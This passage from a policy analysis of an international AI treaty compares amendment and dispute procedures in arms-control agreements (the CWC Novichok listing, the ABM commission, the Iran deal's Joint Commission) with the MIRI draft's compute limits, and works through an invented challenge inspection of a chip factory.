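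They propose tiers of release rather than a ban on open weights. A developer could publish a model only when there is credible evidence that its risks can be managed. They concede that no widespread catastrophic misuse of open models has occurred, but they do not take this as proof of safety, because the models are improving quickly and the first clear evidence of danger might be a disaster. Their proposal depends on tests that can reveal danger in advance, and these tests are still unreliable.

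Both sides reject a simple choice between open and closed models, and differ mainly over when safeguards have to work. Özcan and colleagues want them to work before release, because the developer loses control afterwards. Gomes expects capable models to spread anyway and wants safeguards that still work once they have. The first position is easier to write into a treaty today, because publication is a single public act by a known developer, while the hardware that Gomes's plan needs is mostly unfinished.

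Such a clause could require approval before anyone published a covered model, and exempt smaller models and those already public. It would bind only developers in the countries that had joined. Özcan and colleagues cite a 2024 estimate that open models trailed the best closed ones by 5 to 22 months, depending on the task. If a developer outside the agreement stayed that close behind, the clause would delay the spread of a dangerous ability by a few months to two years.

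## Updating a definition and ruling on doubtful cases

A definition that depends on a number or a list goes out of date, as the FLOP limits on AI training would. The treaty needs a way to change the definition and a way to decide whether a doubtful factory or weapon falls under it. Where the negotiators put the definition in the treaty partly determines how fast either can happen.

### Text or annex

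A treaty's main text contains the promises that governments ratified, often after a vote in parliament, and changing it usually requires a similar procedure. Lists, numbers and methods of measurement tend to go into annexes, which many treaties let governments change faster.

Article XV of the Chemical Weapons Convention sets out two procedures for changing the treaty. To amend the main text, a third of the parties must first support holding a special conference. A majority of all parties must then vote in favour with none against, and every state that voted in favour must ratify the change. A change to an annex that concerns only "matters of an administrative or technical nature" follows a shorter procedure, in which one state can delay the change but cannot block it.

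A limit in the main text is hard to weaken, but it may remain long after it has stopped working. Scher and colleagues note that the parties to the Non-Proliferation Treaty have never amended the treaty. Officials can update a limit in an annex more easily, but they can also loosen or widen it without going back to the legislatures that approved the treaty. The Chemical Weapons Convention reduces this risk by excluding parts of its annexes from the shorter amendment procedure, including the rules on challenge inspections.

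The chemical treaty can have a flexible annex because its ban is in the main text and its schedules only determine what states must declare and open to inspectors. In the MIRI draft, the numbers define the ban, so lowering the training limit from 10²⁴ to 10²³ FLOP would outlaw work that had been lawful, which is hard to describe as a technical change. One solution would be to fix a range in the main text, such as 10²² to 10²⁴ FLOP, and let an annex set the limit within it. Legislatures would then know the strictest and loosest rules they were approving.

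### Adding the Novichok agents

The unlisted nerve agent used in Salisbury in March 2018 belonged to a group known as Novichoks. The United States, Canada and the Netherlands proposed adding two families of chemicals to Schedule 1, and Russia proposed adding five. Both proposals covered the Salisbury agent.

| Step | Time allowed | Western proposal | Russian proposal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Submission | | 16 October 2018 | 29 November 2018 |
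| Director-General's evaluation | 60 days | 14 December 2018 | 29 January 2019 |
| Executive Council's decision | 90 days | In favour, 14 January 2019 | Not adopted, 25 February 2019 |
| Objection by any party | 90 days | Russia, 9 April 2019 | Burundi, 9 April 2019 |
| Decision by all parties | At their next session | 27 November 2019 | 27 November 2019, after changes |
| Entry into force | 180 days after notification | 7 June 2020 | 7 June 2020 |

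The dates come mostly from two companion OPCW decisions, *Technical Change to Schedule 1(A) of the Annex on Chemicals* (2019) and *Changes to Schedule 1 of the Annex on Chemicals* (2019). Costanzi Research gives the date of entry into force. The CWC Coalition's *The 24th Conference of States Parties* (2019), a series of daily reports from the meeting, names the two objectors and reports that many delegations accepted four of Russia's families but doubted that the fifth met the criteria for Schedule 1.

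The Western proposal took 600 days from submission to entry into force. Without Russia's objection, it would have counted as approved in April 2019 and taken effect that October, so the objection delayed it by about eight months. Russia had no veto, because the parties could have passed the proposal by a two-thirds vote, but its objection gave the two sides a reason to bargain. They held consultations over the summer, Russia submitted a modified text in September, and the parties adopted both proposals by consensus on the same day. According to the Arms Control Association's *CWC States Update List of Banned Chemicals*, Russia dropped its opposition to the Western proposal after other states accepted its own.

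Xinhua's *Chemical Weapons Convention Annex to be amended for 1st time* (2019) reports that the chemical schedules had not changed in the 22 years since the treaty entered into force. The delay did little harm because the general purpose criterion already covered Novichoks.

### The Standing Consultative Commission

The 1972 ABM Treaty had only two parties, and its Standing Consultative Commission consisted of an American and a Soviet commissioner with their deputies and advisers. Under Article XIII, the commission was to consider questions of compliance, "situations which may be considered ambiguous" and possible amendments (University of Minnesota Human Rights Library, *Treaty Between the United States of America and the Union of Soviet*, 1972). Either government could block a decision by withholding its agreement. The commission could not impose sanctions (Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation,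 2017).

The commissioners met in private and could publish their proceedings only if both agreed. Robert Buchheim, the American commissioner, defended this in the Senate Foreign Relations Committee's *Briefing on SALT I Compliance* (1979). He thought secrecy had made the exchanges more candid and so helped to solve problems. Although the public was not told what understandings the commission reached, he pointed out that the government informed several committees of Congress about them.

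The commission was slow even when the two sides cooperated. It needed 21 months after the treaty took effect to agree on how to dismantle surplus equipment, and about six years to define testing "in an ABM mode". Its talks on distinguishing regional from strategic missile defences began in late 1993 and ended at its 55th session in August 1997, according to Disarmament Diplomacy's *ABM Treaty Demarcation Agreement* (1997).

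The 1978 definition took effect once the two governments agreed on it, but the 1997 texts never took effect. The Congressional Research Service reported that the Clinton administration planned to submit them to the Senate as amendments after Russia's parliament approved another treaty, START II. The administration also argued that the memorandum on the Soviet Union's successors was not an amendment. A treaty should therefore specify which changes count as amendments. Otherwise, a government's domestic opponents may decide the question.

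New technology caused a different dispute. According to an account reposted by the Danish Peace Academy, the parties had agreed to discuss limits on any future defences based on "other physical principles". In 1985 the Reagan administration argued that it could meanwhile develop and test such defences, including lasers in space. Critics pointed to Article II, which describes an ABM system as "currently consisting of" interceptors, launchers and radars. The word "currently" suggested that these were examples and that the treaty also covered whatever replaced them. An AI treaty could use the same word before a list of chip types.

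The commission also could not rule against either party. The parties were still arguing about the Krasnoyarsk radar at the treaty's third five-year review. Draft instructions in the State Department's *Foreign Relations of the United States, 1981–1988, Volume XLIV, Part 1* directed the American delegation to declare the radar a violation and press for its dismantling, but not to negotiate over it.

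### The Iran deal's Joint Commission

The 2015 Iran nuclear deal created a Joint Commission with eight members: Iran, the six governments that had negotiated with it, and the European Union. Most decisions required consensus, so any member could block them. In January 2016 the commission agreed that Iran did not have to count enriched uranium in certain kinds of waste towards its 300-kilogram limit. The members kept the decision confidential until that December, and critics who learned of it earlier called it a secret exemption. The exemption may have made little practical difference, but outsiders could no longer calculate from the published deal how much enriched uranium Iran was allowed.

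The joint commission set up by the 2015 Iran nuclear deal generally decided by consensus, but it settled disputes over inspectors' access to suspicious sites by vote. Iran and the IAEA had 14 days to reach agreement, the commission then had seven days to decide, and Iran had three more to comply. Five of the eight votes were enough, so the United States, Britain, France, Germany and the European Union could outvote Iran, Russia and China. After the United States left in 2018, the other four needed support from Russia or China.

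Critics thought 24 days gave Iran time to hide evidence. Supporters answered that uranium traces can survive for years, which is a good reply for a site where someone has handled nuclear material. The same answer would not work for AI training, because the operator of a large data centre could finish a prohibited run on the first day and delete the files.

The deal also reversed the usual effect of a veto. If a party complained of a serious breach and about five weeks of talks failed, it could notify the UN Security Council. The old UN sanctions would then return after 30 days unless the Council passed a resolution to keep them lifted, which any permanent member could veto. Britain, France and Germany used this procedure in August 2025, and the UN restored the sanctions the next month, though Iran, Russia and China called the result invalid.

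| Procedure | Who could block a decision | Time |
|---|---|---|
| Amending the chemical treaty's text | Any party, by voting against | No limit on ratification |
| Changing the chemical schedules | More than a third of those voting | 600 days in 2018–2020 |
| Standing Consultative Commission | Either party | About six years for one definition |
| Joint Commission, most decisions | Any member | About six months for the exemption |
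| Joint Commission, access to a site | Four of the eight members | 24 days at most |

### Thirty days under the MIRI draft

Article III of the MIRI draft combines a fast technical decision with a political veto. If waiting would pose a security risk, the Director-General of the inspection agency may immediately change the limits on training, the size above which parties must declare a cluster, or the boundaries of restricted research. The change lapses after 30 days unless the Executive Council approves it, and either the United States or China could block approval. The council appoints the Director-General for four years and can dismiss them at any time.

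If efficiency triples each year, a run at a fixed FLOP limit can do after one year what would have taken three times as many FLOP at the start. The table shows this multiple for several delays.

| Delay | Example | What a fixed limit allows by the end |
|---|---|---|
| 30 days | Emergency change under the MIRI draft | 1.09 times as much |
| 600 days | The Novichok listing | 6.1 times |
| 3 years | Interval between the MIRI draft's review conferences | 27 times |
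| 6 years | The 1978 definition of ABM testing | 729 times |

The emergency procedure would be fast enough to help after a sudden advance such as the transformer, because the Director-General could lower the limit the same day. The chemical treaty's procedure can take up to 420 days even if nobody objects.

The old limit returns on day 31 if either Washington or Beijing refuses to approve the new one. Each would have companies that gain from the old limit, and each might suspect that the new one favours the other. Another clause of the draft lets each council member veto the agency's decisions, so a member might be able to cancel the change on its first day. The draft does not specify whether the Director-General may reissue a change that has lapsed. Under Article III the agency "proposes" changes to technical definitions, but under Article XIV it "may change" them subject to a veto, so it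 is unclear whether an ordinary change takes effect if the council does nothing. The emergency list does not include the definition of an AI chip.

Scher and colleagues defend the consensus rule because it protects the limits from short-term pressure to relax them. That would be a good reason if the technology didn't change, but an unchanged limit becomes looser in effect as efficiency improves, and any one party can veto tightening it.

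A treaty could instead lower the limit automatically and require consensus to stop the reduction. At the assumed rate, the limit of 10²⁴ FLOP would fall by two-thirds each year. The cluster limit would also have to fall, from sixteen H100s to one in about two and a half years, and inspectors can't realistically look for single chips. Scher and colleagues expect that consumer computers would eventually become dangerous if the trend continued, and doubt that anyone could monitor them. An automatic reduction would therefore work for only a few years unless the draft's restrictions on research also slowed the trend.

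The draft gives other countries even less say. An amendment takes effect for every party as soon as the Executive Council agrees, and parties outside the council can only make recommendations. Japan or Brazil could join under one set of rules and later be bound by another. This procedure makes the treaty quicker to change, but many governments would probably insist on a vote or a right to opt out before they joined.

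### Agreements with no oversight

Many arms control agreements have no body to which a party could take a dispute. In *What 80 Years of Arms Control Teaches Us About Military AI*, Wan, Tefera and colleagues (2026) examined 128 agreements from 1817 to 2021 in a database at Uppsala University's Alva Myrdal Centre and sorted them by level of oversight: independent verification, reporting by the parties themselves, consultation, or none. The largest group, nearly 40 per cent or about 50 agreements, had no oversight. There were 17 new agreements with independent verification in the 1990s and none in the 2000s.

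These figures are a rough guide. They come from a two-day research sprint in April 2026 by about 60 professionals, early-career researchers and students. According to one heading in the article, 40 per cent of regulated weapons have no oversight, but the researchers counted agreements rather than weapons, and gave a minor agreement the same weight as the Chemical Weapons Convention. They also define the top level by access for an independent body, yet one of their examples is the INF Treaty, under which the two superpowers inspected each other.

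In *Trust but Quantify*, Miars, Riley and colleagues (2026), another team from the sprint, scored verification in 31 agreements on six features, such as how far inspectors can go and whether inspections happen automatically. Users can change the weight of each feature and see how the rankings change, so whether one treaty has stronger verification than another depends partly on which features the reader values.

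### An invented dispute over a phone-chip factory

The countries, factory and figures in this example are invented, but the deadlines come from the MIRI draft. The example treaty adds a presumption, similar to the American one, that any chip with 30 billion or more transistors counts as an AI chip unless its maker shows otherwise.

Norland declares a fab that makes only phone processors, using 20,000 wafers a month and a 5-nanometre process. At 600 working chips per wafer, it should ship 12 million chips a month, but its rival Westmark finds only 10.8 million in trade records. The missing chips correspond to 2,000 wafers, which could yield 80,000 large AI chips a month at 40 per wafer. But the shortfall could also arise if Norland got only 540 working phone chips from each wafer.

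| Day | What happens |
|---|---|
| 0 | Westmark notifies Norland, the Director-General and the Executive Council |
| 2 | Norland acknowledges the complaint, within the 36 hours allowed |
| 5 | Norland blames faulty chips but withholds its production records as trade secrets |
| 6 | Westmark requests a challenge inspection |
| 9 | The council approves it; the draft sets no deadline for this step |
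| 10 | Inspectors enter, within the 24 hours allowed |
| 20 | The council rules |

A wafer spends about three months in an advanced fab, so around 60,000 are in progress at any time. If Westmark is right, about 6,000 of them carry AI chips. They would fill 240 standard carriers, which a few lorries could remove overnight. The draft therefore lets officials inspect vehicles leaving the site during the 24 hours before the inspectors enter.

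The inspectors take 30 wafers at random from different carriers. If a tenth of all wafers contain AI chips, the chance that the sample includes none of them is 0.9³⁰, or about 4 per cent. The inspectors find three wafers with dies of about 800 square millimetres, roughly nine times the size of a phone processor. At the process's maximum density, such a die could hold 107 billion transistors. The presumption now applies unless Norland can prove that the chips are harmless.

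Norland admits the large dies are not phone processors and says they direct traffic in computer networks. It gives the inspectors a finished chip and the design file. A laboratory matches the chip to the wafers and finds that the chip has no large matrix circuits and performs far below the treaty's limit for AI chips. The council rules that Norland made no AI chips but filed a false declaration, and orders permanent monitoring of the fab.

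The ruling would depend on different facts under other definitions.

| Definition | Decisive fact | Who must prove it | Likely result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Purpose: no chips for prohibited AI work | What Norland and its customers intend | Westmark | No finding, since the contracts look ordinary |
| Process node: 28 nanometres or better | The process used | Nobody, since Norland declared it | The whole fab is covered, including its phone chips |
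| Performance: speed above a limit | The speed of a finished chip | Westmark, which first has to get one | No breach, but only if Norland supplies a chip |
| Presumption: 30 billion transistors | The transistor count, then what the chip does | Inspectors prove the count, Norland the rest | No AI chips; Norland would have lost if it had withheld the chip |

The treaty also has to specify whether the fab keeps running during those 20 days. If it closed, Norland would lose about 7.2 million phone processors. If it stayed open and the accusation were true, about 53,000 AI chips could go unaccounted for. Under the draft, the fab would keep running because Norland denies making AI chips.

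A better interim rule would let phone processors leave the factory but keep any die big enough to hold 30 billion transistors in sealed storage. An honest manufacturer would lose a few weeks' sales of its large chips. The rule would need cameras or inspectors already in place at the factory exits when a complaint was made.

In this example, neither country sits on the Executive Council. If Norland were the United States or China, it could veto both the inspection and the ruling. Scher and colleagues modelled their challenge inspections on those of the Chemical Weapons Convention, but under that convention an inspection goes ahead unless three-quarters of its own Executive Council vote within 12 hours to stop it. The two leading AI powers may not accept that rule for their own fabs. A treaty could at least require the large chips to stay in the sealed store until the council reached a decision,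 so a government that vetoed an inspection could not use or sell them.
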